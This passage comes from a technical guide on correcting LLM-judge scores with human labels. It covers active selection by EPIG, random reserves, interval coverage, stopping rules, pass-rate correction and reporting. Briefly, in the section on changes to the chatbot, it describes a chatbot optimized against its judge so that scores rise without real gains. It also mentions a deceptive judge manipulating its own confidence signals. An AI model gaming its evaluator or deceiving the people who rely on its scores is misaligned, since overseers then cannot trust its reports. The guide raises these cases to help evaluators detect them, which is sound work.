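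Simpler rules have failed in this way on real data. In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) trained a classifier to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.3% of a collection of social media comments. All 50 hateful comments in the starting set targeted Muslims, as might happen if someone had found them with a keyword search. Each selection rule chose another 1,000 comments for labelling. With random selection, the final classifier recognised 17% of the hate speech against other religions. It recognised 9% with BALD and 2% with a rule that picks the least confident predictions. The classifier had confidently labelled most of these comments harmless, so rules that favour uncertain predictions passed over them.

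The most successful rule trained a second classifier to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones, and requested labels for the comments least like those already labelled. It raised the share to 55%. Another rule that looks for unfamiliar items found no more than random selection, so looking for them does not reliably solve the problem. On news articles, where the topics were easier to tell apart, every rule except random selection recovered at least 86% of the topic missing from the starting set. Silcock and Löwe did not test EPIG.

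The simplest protection is to reserve part of the budget for answers drawn at random from the whole pool. If a slice holds a share s of the outputs, n random labels include at least one from it with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ:

| Slice's share of the outputs | 50 random labels | 100 random labels | 200 random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 2% | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 0.92 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |

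A random pilot of 50 therefore has a 64% chance of including a vaccine answer, and a reserve of 100 has an 87% chance. A single label is only a hint, because if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, about five in 100 random labels will differ from their predictions by two points or more by chance. When a random label is far from its prediction, the company should send raters a few more answers of the same kind. It also has to re-estimate the slice's variance, because if the slice's standard deviation stays fixed at 0.1, a label two points below its prediction lowers the slice's estimate by only 0.02 points.

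Reserving some labels for random selection need not change how many each slice gets. In the original three-slice example, 100 random labels would include about 80 from A, 15 from B and 5 from C. If EPIG then chooses the other 100, the totals come to 116, 53 and 31, the same as when it chooses all 200. The company could draw up to about 145 of the 200 labels at random without changing the split, provided it drew them first and the model learned from them.

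Comparing a judge's verdicts with a second judge's can suggest which outputs humans should check. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors on JudgeBench, a benchmark for judges. Both judges made the other 15 errors, so comparing their verdicts would not have revealed them.

### Rare failures and intervals that are too narrow

Even a generous reserve will miss failures that are much rarer than 2%, and guided selection can make estimates of their frequency misleading. The credit-card data that Wu and colleagues set aside contain 142,404 transactions, of which 223 (about 0.15%) were fraudulent. With a budget of 2.5%, or about 3,560 labels, they computed 95% confidence intervals for the fraud rate in 1,000 runs of each method:

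| Method | Intervals that contained the true rate |
|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 92.1% |
| PPI | 92.1% |
| Sequential active inference | 82.0% |
| Pro-Active Inference | 64.6% |
| PPAT | 63.4% |

Wu and colleagues suspect that 39 of the frauds caused much of the trouble. The initial model had given each of them a fraud probability below 1%, so guided selection was unlikely to pick them. All three guided methods combined guided and random selection in equal parts, which gave every transaction at least a 1.25% chance of selection. If the guided half added almost nothing to that chance for these 39, a run would miss all of them 61% of the time, and its estimate would then be about 17% too low. A run that included one would give it a weight of 80, which would raise the estimate by more than a third of the true rate and make the interval much wider. The estimates are right on average, but most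 runs miss these frauds and give a low estimate with a narrow interval.

The half-and-half mix limits the variance, as it did when the company swapped its beliefs about two groups, but it doesn't guarantee that a normal approximation is accurate. Uniform sampling also fell slightly short of 95%, probably because a typical sample contained only five or six frauds.

The warning sign is an interval that depends on only a few failures. If 15 of the company's 10,000 answers are dangerous, 200 random labels have only a 26% chance of including one. If none of the 200 is dangerous, the company can still report an exact upper bound. It can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.5%, because at that rate a sample of 200 would have less than a 5% chance of containing no dangerous answers. To find the dangerous answers, the company should have people read every answer that the judge or a keyword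 search flags, and draw a random sample from the rest.

### When the residual model is wrong

The company uses its residual model both to choose answers and to predict their scores, so a mistake in the model can distort both. Suppose the judge scores very short and very long answers one point too low but is accurate on medium ones, and each group makes up a third of the pool. The company models the residual as a straight line in length. Labels at the two ends determine a line most precisely, so EPIG picks short and long answers. Their residuals are all about +1, so the company raises every score by a point, including the medium ones that were already right. The mean squared error is 0.33. With labels spread evenly over the three groups, the company would have raised scores by 0.67, reduced the error to 0.22, and been able to see that the line doesn't fit.

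Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split the error of such a model into three parts. Let f* be the true function, f̄ the best approximation that the model allows, and f̂ the function fitted to the labels. Averaged over the target distribution,

E(f̂ − f*)² = E(f̄ − f*)² + E(f̂ − f̄)² + 2E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)].

In the example, the first term is 0.22 whichever answers the company labels, and the second adds 0.11 if it labels only the ends. The third term is zero for a straight line. In other models it can be positive, when the two kinds of error reinforce each other, or negative, when they partly cancel. Tang and colleagues' selection rule combines information gain with two more terms, one for labels that resemble the target distribution and one for labels that push the fit in the opposite direction to the model's own error. In their experiments,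 this rule did better than information gain alone, representativeness alone, or those two combined.

Another approach prepares for the worst case. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, treat the choice of experiment as a game against an opponent who makes the model as misleading as possible, within a set distance of the assumed one. The solution changes both the analysis and the selection. In the analysis, Bayes' rule uses the likelihood raised to a power α between 0 and 1, so that each label counts for less. With normal noise, an α of 0.5 doubles the noise variance, and four labels count as two. In the selection, a quantity called Sibson's α-mutual information replaces the EIG. When α is close to 1, it is roughly

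EIG − ½(1 − α) × variance of log(posterior/prior).

The EIG is the average of that logarithm, so the correction lowers the rank of experiments whose benefit varies a lot across outcomes.

Abdulsamad and colleagues simulated data that were more erratic than the model assumed. Ordinary posteriors were badly overconfident, and lowering α improved coverage. Compared with standard design, their method reduced estimation error from 0.106 to 0.071 in a simulated trial that divided 100 people between two versions of a product, but only from 0.257 to 0.247 in a linear regression. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) describes a related method that also changes both the selection and the analysis. In the two-version trial, its errors were 4% to 15% larger than those of Abdulsamad and colleagues' method at the same values of α below 1.

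One drawback of this robustness is that there is no settled way to choose α, which Abdulsamad and colleagues call a subjective choice. Another is that most models need nested simulations, which give noisy and biased scores. In the two-version trial, strong settings put all 100 people in one group. That design had a low average error, but a company that did the same with its slices would leave one without labels. A lower α would not help with the vaccine answers either, because it gives labels less weight, so they correct an overconfident prior even more slowly.

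For a company estimating an average, the usual protection is the half-and-half mix with random selection. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, let the data set the proportion. If π is the company's own choice and π₀ is the equal probability, they use

π_ρ ∝ π^(1−ρ) π₀^ρ,

where ρ = 0 keeps the company's choice and ρ = 1 gives random selection. They estimate each answer's squared residual, ê², from an initial batch of labels, and look for the ρ that minimizes the sum of ê²/π_ρ. However, if the company has already set π in proportion to ê, this always returns ρ = 0, even when ê is badly wrong. They therefore assume that the estimates may be off by a total distance of c and minimize the worst case. When c limits the root of the summed squared mistakes, the worst case is

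Σ ê(x)²/π_ρ(x) + c √(Σ 1/π_ρ(x)²).

The second term is large whenever some probabilities are tiny, so a higher c moves the selection towards random.

On a survey taken after the 2020 US election, this method was never worse than random selection or ordinary active inference, even with a small initial batch. On three text-annotation tasks, selecting by GPT-4o's stated confidence often led to wide intervals, while the robust version was almost never worse than random. But the initial batch uses part of the budget, the guarantee holds only for large samples, and a poor choice of c can make the selection too close to random or too far from it. Li and colleagues set c by cross-validation, which is hard to do well with 50 pilot labels.

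Dropping uncertainty from the selection may be simpler. In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) reran Zrnic and Candès's code on the survey data with different mixes of uncertainty-based and random selection. Random selection alone gave slightly narrower intervals than the usual half-and-half mix, and on three other datasets its intervals were about as narrow or narrower. They also analysed rules that use past answers but not the features of the current one, and found that the probability of requesting a label should settle at the constant rate that the budget allows. The current answer's features might still help, but in their experiments a rule that used them did no better than one that soon became constant. Both rules beat random selection with fixed predictions, so the gain probably came from updating the predictions.

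### Labelled answers that don't represent the pool

Because EPIG's picks don't represent the pool, correcting the judge by their average residual can make both the estimated average and individual scores less accurate. Suppose the judge gave a 4 to equal numbers of formal and informal answers, and people would give the formal ones 3.5 on average and the informal ones 4.5, so the judge's 4s are right on average across the pool. If EPIG picks three formal answers for every informal one, the average residual among the labelled answers is −0.25. Lowering every 4 by a quarter of a point then raises the mean squared error across the pool from 0.25 to 0.31, because the informal answers were already scored too low.

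Du and colleagues derive the general relation for comparisons between answers. For single scores, it becomes

average residual among labels = average residual r in the pool + pool average of (w − 1)r,

where w is how many times as likely an answer is to be chosen as under random selection. In the example, w is 1.5 for formal answers and 0.5 for informal ones. The last term is zero only if the selection is unrelated to the residuals, and EPIG gives no reason to expect that.

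The sign of this problem is that the judge's average error on the EPIG labels differs from its average error on the random reserve by more than chance would explain. The company can fix it by adding the missing feature, here formality, to the residual model. If it doesn't know which feature is missing, it should calibrate the judge on the random labels alone or weight the EPIG labels by 1/w.

Tang and colleagues' bound on prediction error shows when unrepresentative labels become dangerous. It is proportional to the largest ratio of an output type's share of the target distribution to its share of the labels. In the three-slice example, EPIG's split makes the largest ratio 80% to 58%, or about 1.4, which is harmless. If a slice has no labels, as with the vaccine answers, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

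### Disagreement that looks like ignorance

EPIG discounts disagreement among raters only if the model has the right noise variance. Suppose the judge has no bias on the routine answers in slice A, but raters disagree strongly about them. The noise variance there is 4, but the company assumes 1 everywhere. By chance, the average of four residuals will typically be about one point from zero. If the company then re-estimates the slice's variance, as in the earlier example, it mistakes this noise for an offset with a variance of 0.75. The EPIG of a fifth label rises from 0.0015 to 0.010 nats, and the company pays for labels on answers that raters will keep disagreeing about.

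The mistake becomes apparent as more labels come in. In Lail's dice experiment, the epistemic estimate fell from 0.190 to 0.052 as the model was given up to ten rolls, while the aleatoric estimate stayed between 0.85 and 0.87. If the company keeps buying labels in a slice and its predictions there don't improve, it should have second raters grade a few of those answers and give the slice its own noise variance.

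A rule that separates the two kinds of uncertainty also needs evidence from outside the judge. Lail simulated a judge whose accuracy varied but whose stated confidence was uninformative. When the rankings used only signals from the judge, ranking by epistemic uncertainty beat ranking by total uncertainty by 3.6 percentage points of the best possible gain, compared with about 50 when confidence was informative. The advantage rose to 23.5 points when a moderately good independent measure of each item's familiarity was added.

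Raters can also be wrong, for example about whether a dose is correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that the judge's estimated error rates then measure agreement with the raters rather than with the truth. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and the judge and the raters each accept 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, the judge accepts only 82% of the answers that raters call correct, so it looks worse than it is. The company can correct for this if it knows the raters' error rates, for instance from a few answers that a senior pharmacist has checked. The correction fails if the judge and the raters tend to accept the same fluent but wrong answers.

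### Changes to the judge or the chatbot

Old human labels remain useful when the company replaces its judge. The company can score the same 10,000 answers with the new judge and subtract those scores from the existing human labels, which gives new residuals without more human grading. But EPIG chose many of the labeled answers because of doubts about the old judge, and the new one may fail on different answers, so the labels on randomly chosen answers are the safest to reuse.

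When the chatbot changes, the existing human labels are for answers it no longer gives. The company can carry over the slice offsets as a prior, with extra variance for possible drift. After 31 labels, the offset of slice C has a standard deviation of 0.18. If an update may have moved the offset by about half a point, the standard deviation rises to 0.53, and the EPIG of a new C answer rises from 0.00002 to 0.0012 nats, high enough for raters to be assigned C answers again. Without the extra variance, the standard deviation would stay at 0.18 even if the correction were outdated.

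The residuals become most misleading when the company optimizes the chatbot against the judge. Suppose human scores and the judge's errors are independent and each have a standard deviation of half a point. The chatbot writes 16 answers to each question and sends the one that the judge scores highest. The judge's average score rises by about 1.25 points, but the average human score rises by only 0.62. The rest of the judge's increase is error, so residuals that used to average zero now average −0.62. A model with a fitted slope would have predicted this. Training the chatbot on the judge's scores can do more harm, because it may produce kinds of answers that were not in the old pool, much as Nahal and colleagues' program drifted towards molecules that its predictor overrated.

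The warning sign is a rise in the judge's average score without a matching rise in human labels on a fresh random sample. The company should draw that sample from the new chatbot's answers after every substantial update. It should be especially careful if it uses the judge's own signals to decide how much to trust the judge, because Lail's method has no defence against a deceptive judge that manipulates those signals.

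### Checks

Four checks catch most of these failures, and the first two need only the random labels.

1. **Prediction error on the random labels.** The company predicts each human score before the model learns from it, and compares the errors with those of the judge's raw scores. It also divides each squared error by the variance that the model predicted. With 50 labels, these ratios should average about 1, and a value above 1.4 suggests that the model is overconfident. The company should also look at each slice separately, because overall scores can hide a failure. In Silcock and Löwe's hate-speech test, random selection's overall score was not significantly below the best, although it missed most of the hate speech against the other religions.

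2. **Interval coverage.** About 45 of 50 random labels should fall inside the model's 90% prediction intervals, and 40 or fewer is a warning. For the interval around an average, the company can generate artificial human scores that include a few large residuals, repeat the whole selection 1,000 times, and count how often the interval contains the known average.

3. **Comparison with random choice.** The company fits one copy of the residual model to 50 labels that EPIG chose and another to 50 random labels, then tests both on random labels that neither copy has used. With a small test set, only a large difference will show.

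4. **Comparison with least-labelled-first.** This rule sends each new label to the slice with the fewest labels, and a similar rule matched the epistemic ranking in Lail's test on sentence pairs. The company can try it on old data or in simulation without buying labels. In the three-slice example, it leaves an average offset variance of 0.013 after 200 labels, compared with 0.011 for EPIG and 0.015 for random selection. If the difference is that small on the company's own data, the simpler rule is the safer choice, because it can't skip a slice that the company wrongly trusts.

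## Setting the budget, stopping and reporting

### How many human labels to buy

The easiest way to set a budget is to decide how precisely the company wants to know the chatbot's average score. With n random human labels, a 95% interval for the average extends 1.96σ/√n on either side, where σ is the standard deviation of the human scores. A judge whose scores have a correlation of ρ with people's reduces the variance by the factor 1 − ρ², so an interval of ±h takes

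n = (1.96σ/h)² (1 − ρ²)

labels. If σ is 1, h is 0.1 and ρ is 0.7, that is 384 × 0.51, or about 196 labels, against 384 without the judge. Halving the interval to ±0.05 quadruples both numbers. The chatbot company's human scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 and a correlation of 0.65 with the judge's, so it would need about 320 labels for ±0.1, and its 200 labels give ±0.13.

This calculation ignores the size of the pool. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the effective sample size for a pool of N outputs as

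n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)].

If the 10,000 answers are a sample of all the answers the chatbot will give, the company needs 200 labels instead of 196. With a pool of 1,000, it needs 241, because the judge's average over a smaller pool is less certain.

The calculation also assumes that ρ is known. If a pilot of 50 labels finds a correlation of 0.7, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.52 to 0.82, which means a budget of between 127 and 279 labels. *Metric Match* estimates this correlation with 32.5% fewer human labels than random selection. It draws 20 random subsets of the pool and has people grade the one where the judge's correlation with other LLMs is closest to that correlation over the whole pool. This reduces error but can bias the estimate, so the labels are better suited to planning than to the final estimate.

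The 196 labels are for estimating one average. Estimating an average for each of three slices with the same precision would take about 196 labels per slice. The formula doesn't give the number of labels needed to correct individual scores, so the company has to work that number out by simulating its residual model.

Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4, where it raised the effective sample size by 57% on average, and not worth using if ρ² is below 0.2. They also suggest that each system being compared needs at least 30 random human labels. Arawjo's software reports no corrected statistics below 15. The company also needs to tune its judge on answers outside the labelled set. If it rewrites the judge's prompt after looking at the labelled answers, the judge will fit them unusually well and the correction will be too small.

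### A two-stage design

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, plans the judge's scores and the human labels together. The judge scores every output, and then people grade a random subsample with known selection probabilities. The estimator is the one used in active inference, except that it replaces the judge's raw score with a prediction of the human score based on it. Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it is valid if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are right. Here the company sets the selection probabilities itself, so the estimate is valid even if the predictions are wrong.

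Suppose the company wants the precision that 200 human labels would give without a judge, and the judge's scores explain 70% of the variance in human scores. Kim's formula, which agrees with Arawjo's, gives a requirement of 65 human labels if the judge scores 2,000 outputs and about 92 if it scores 400. The company needs at least 60 human labels however many outputs the judge scores.

Kim also gives more labels to kinds of output on which the judge predicts human scores poorly. One example has two kinds of output, with 500 of each, and the judge explains 80% of the variance in human scores for one kind and 30% for the other. The design that needs the fewest labels takes 33 from the well-predicted kind and 61 from the other, 94 in total. Kim compares this with a design that needs 195, but that design takes 150 of them from the well-predicted kind, where labels are least useful. Sampling every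 output with equal probability would need about 101 labels, so Kim's design reduces the number by only around 7%. Across Kim's examples, the reduction relative to equal probabilities reached 12.9% when the judge explained 80% and 10% of the variance, and was just over 2% when it explained 60% and 30%.

Group size can matter more. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* grouped a model's answers by stated confidence and estimated its accuracy from 200 labels. Labeling the same number of answers from each group gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points, while labeling in proportion to group size gave 2.46. The ideal split, which requires knowing whether every answer is correct, gave 2.41.

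That paper also describes a problem with using a pilot to allocate later labels. If all ten pilot answers from a slice happen to be correct, the slice looks uniform and gets few further labels, so the chance result from the pilot dominates the slice's average. To avoid this bias, the company can count the pilot answers as known and estimate the rest of the slice from the later labels alone. In a slice of 500 answers with ten in the pilot, the later labels then determine 98% of the estimate. Kluger and Bates's weights for several waves make more use of the pilot.

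### A proposed division of the budget

No published experiment has tested how to divide human labels between random selection and EPIG when the prior comes from an LLM judge. The split below is therefore only a proposal for a company that has a budget of 200 human labels and wants both corrected scores and a trustworthy average.

| Part | Labels | Selection | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 50 | Random | Estimate the offset, slope and variances |
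| Guided part | 100 | EPIG, in batches | Correct the scores |
| Check | 50 | Random | Test the corrected scores |

The pilot's 50 labels are well above Arawjo's minimum of 30, and Morandi's straight-line correction barely improved after 30 to 50 labels. The check is as large as the pilot because tests of prediction error and interval coverage are not very informative with fewer labels. Together, the two random samples have an 87% chance of including at least one item from a slice that makes up 2% of the pool.

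Using half the labels for guided selection makes the estimated average less precise. With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.7, the 100 random labels give an interval of ±0.14, compared with ±0.10 if all 200 were random. A company that only wants an average should therefore choose all 200 outputs at random.

The company should draw the check answers at the start, exclude them from the pool EPIG selects from, and mix them into the raters' lists so that raters treat them like any others. It must keep their labels out of the model until the test is over. It can then refit the model on all 200 labels to produce the final scores.

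Random selection is the better choice for budgets under about 100 labels. Judging by Frey's experiments, a pilot and a check would leave too few labels for EPIG to overtake simpler rules. With a budget of 1,000 labels, a larger share should be chosen at random, because EPIG's advantage in the three-slice example had nearly disappeared by 200 labels.

### When to stop

A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true average if the company computes it once, after a number of labels chosen in advance. If the company recomputes the interval as labels arrive, each further look adds another chance to miss. With normally distributed scores and 20 evenly spaced looks, the interval misses the true average at least once in about 25% of runs. If the chatbot's true average were exactly 3.5 and the company stopped as soon as the interval lay entirely above or below 3.5, it would report a difference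 that doesn't exist in about a quarter of runs. *CELEUS* (2026) gives the same warning about repeatedly updating an interval and using it to decide when to stop.

The remedy is a confidence sequence, which *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a series of intervals whose coverage holds at all times simultaneously. There is at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true value, so the company can stop whenever it likes.

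Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, build such a sequence from judges' scores and human labels. Their method goes through the outputs in random order and decides at random, with a known probability π, whether to send each one to a person. For every candidate average μ it keeps an account that starts at 1. Leaving out a scaling factor, each output contributes

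S = f − μ + (R/π)(y − f),

where f is a prediction based on the judges' scores and R is 1 if a person graded the output and 0 otherwise. The account is then multiplied by 1 + βS, where β is a stake chosen before the label arrives.

If μ is the true average, S averages zero even if the predictions are bad. The account then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. Accounts for wrong averages tend to grow. The interval contains every candidate whose account has stayed below that level. It remains valid if grading stops early because the 1-in-20 limit covers the whole game.

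Gao and colleagues use equal selection probabilities until they have 30 labels. After that, they make π proportional to the predicted standard deviation of the human label, with a fixed minimum. In a simulation, this required about 10% fewer labels than equal probabilities. Probabilities based on the judges' uncertainty did about as well as equal ones, and those based on disagreement between judges did markedly worse. EPIG could also set the probabilities, as long as every answer keeps some chance of selection.

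On Chatbot Arena data, the method needed about 870 human labels to estimate a judge's rate of agreement with people to within ±0.05, and the strongest competing method needed about 1,100. A random sample of a size fixed in advance would need only about 360 labels for the same precision, even without any judge's scores. In the simulation, which had a target of 2,000 labels, the final anytime-valid interval was nearly 60% wider than an interval computed only once.

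A company with 200 labels should therefore usually fix the sample size in advance. If it wants one chance to stop early, it can check the results at 100 and 200 labels, using a 97.5% interval each time. The chance that either interval misses the true value is then at most 5%, and the intervals are only 14% wider than ordinary 95% intervals. Gao and colleagues' method is better suited to continuous monitoring, although it assumes that human labels contain no errors and that the kinds of output don't change over time.

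### Stopping when EPIG falls

A company might instead stop when the highest EPIG in the pool falls below some threshold. At that point, by the residual model's estimate, no single label would improve its predictions much. This is a good reason to stop choosing outputs by EPIG and spend the remaining money on labels for randomly chosen ones.

A low expected predictive information gain (EPIG) doesn't guarantee that the scores are right. EPIG was almost zero for the vaccine answers, although their scores were two points too high. A rule that stops grading when EPIG is low can also miss labels that are useful only in combination, such as two grades from a rater of unknown strictness.

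The closest tested method comes from *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute. It stops repeated test runs of a language model when the Bayesian interval for the model's score is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking. In nine tests of about 2,000 planned runs each, it cut 57% to 97% of the runs and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

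However, in a simulation of yes-or-no results, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch describes the threshold as a target for precision, not a guarantee of accuracy, and warns that selecting test items adaptively may invalidate the stopping decision. EPIG selects items adaptively, so there is even less reason to trust a threshold on EPIG.

### Correcting a pass rate

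If the judge gives verdicts instead of scores, the company can correct its pass rate with two numbers. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity, q₀, is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. If p is the judge's pass rate, the true rate is

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The earlier judge rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of incorrect ones. Correcting its 60% pass rate for these errors gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 − 1), or 50%.

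The company has to estimate q₁ and q₀ from human labels, and Lee and colleagues carry that uncertainty into the interval. With n verdicts from the judge, and human labels on m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect answers, the variance is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

With 10,000 verdicts and 100 human labels of each type, the 95% interval is about ±9 percentage points. A company that treated q₁ and q₀ as exact would report ±1.6 points.

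Ignoring the judge and using 200 random human labels would give ±7 points, which is better than the corrected rate. Human labels alone often do better. Lee and colleagues show that a judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity beats them only if the true rate lies between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini did so on an easier benchmark. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, only 6 of 56 pairings of a model and a judge reduced the number of human labels needed on a set of difficult exam questions, and none did on questions with images.

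Prediction-powered inference would give about ±5.5 points with the same 200 labels if they were a random sample of the pool. It does better than the sensitivity correction because it also uses the share of labelled answers that are correct. The sensitivity correction is meant for labels that come from a different set of answers. Suppose the company labelled answers in spring, when half were correct and the judge passed 60%. In winter the chatbot is right 90% of the time and the judge passes 84%. Adding spring's average residual of −10 points gives 74%, while the sensitivity correction gives the correct 90%.

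This works only if the judge's two error rates stay the same. They will change if winter brings more answers from a slice that the judge often misgrades. Labels chosen by EPIG also distort the estimated rates, because they overrepresent some slices, so the company should estimate both rates from random or properly weighted labels.

### Errors in the human labels

When an answer depends on a fact, such as a dose, the same correction applies to the raters. Suppose 90% of the answers are correct, and the raters accept 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. They will accept 82% of all answers, and the formula converts this back to 90%.

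The correction makes the interval much wider. With 200 random human labels, the uncorrected interval is ±5 points around the wrong figure of 82%. If the company knows the raters' error rates exactly, the corrected interval is ±7 points around 90%. If it estimates them from 50 answers that a senior pharmacist has also checked, the interval is about ±12 points. More ordinary labels could never bring that below ±10, so the company would do better to buy more of the pharmacist's time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* notes that with one label per answer and no information about the raters' reliability, the data generally can't determine the true rate.

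For a question of taste, such as whether an answer sounds polite, the target is the average human opinion, because there is no separate truth. The company should say whose opinion it measured.

### What to record and report

A judge can agree closely with human raters and still need correction. Arawjo constructed an example in which a judge biased toward longer texts compared two versions of a feedback tool on 60 transcripts. The plainer version was truly 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale, but it wrote shorter texts, and the judge scored it 0.08 points lower. The judge's agreement with the human labels was still 0.83, where 1 is perfect. With 15 human labels per version, the corrected difference was 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

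In Arawjo's simulations with numerical scores, uncorrected judges produced the most false findings when agreement was almost perfect. A likely reason is that such judges have little random error, so even a small bias looks statistically significant.

The company should store the selection probability of every label, along with the judge's score, the rater and the round of selection. Anyone can then reweight the labels to estimate a different figure later, such as the share of answers below 3 or the average for winter questions. A label that EPIG picked with certainty has no usable probability, so the company should mark it to let others exclude it when they estimate averages.

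Arawjo's checklist for studies that combine human and LLM grades covers the judge, the raters, the sampling and the correction. With additions for EPIG, a reader of such an evaluation needs to know:

1. what the company wanted to learn, and which outputs the result is meant to cover;
2. the judge's exact model version, prompt, settings and rating scale, and which data the company used to tune it;
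3. who the raters were, what question they answered, whether they saw the judge's scores, how well they agreed, and how the company combined their grades;
4. how many labels came from random selection and how many from EPIG, with the selection probabilities;
5. the features, slices and prior variances in the residual model, and which of them the company set by hand;
6. the judge's raw result next to the corrected one, the method of correction, and an interval that includes the uncertainty from the human labels;
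7. the squared correlation between judge and human scores on the random labels, and the effective sample size;
8. whether the company fixed the number of labels in advance, and if not, its stopping rule and how often it looked;
9. how well the corrected scores and the judge's raw scores predicted the held-back labels, overall and in each slice;
10. which slices had few or no human labels, so that their scores depend mainly on the prior.
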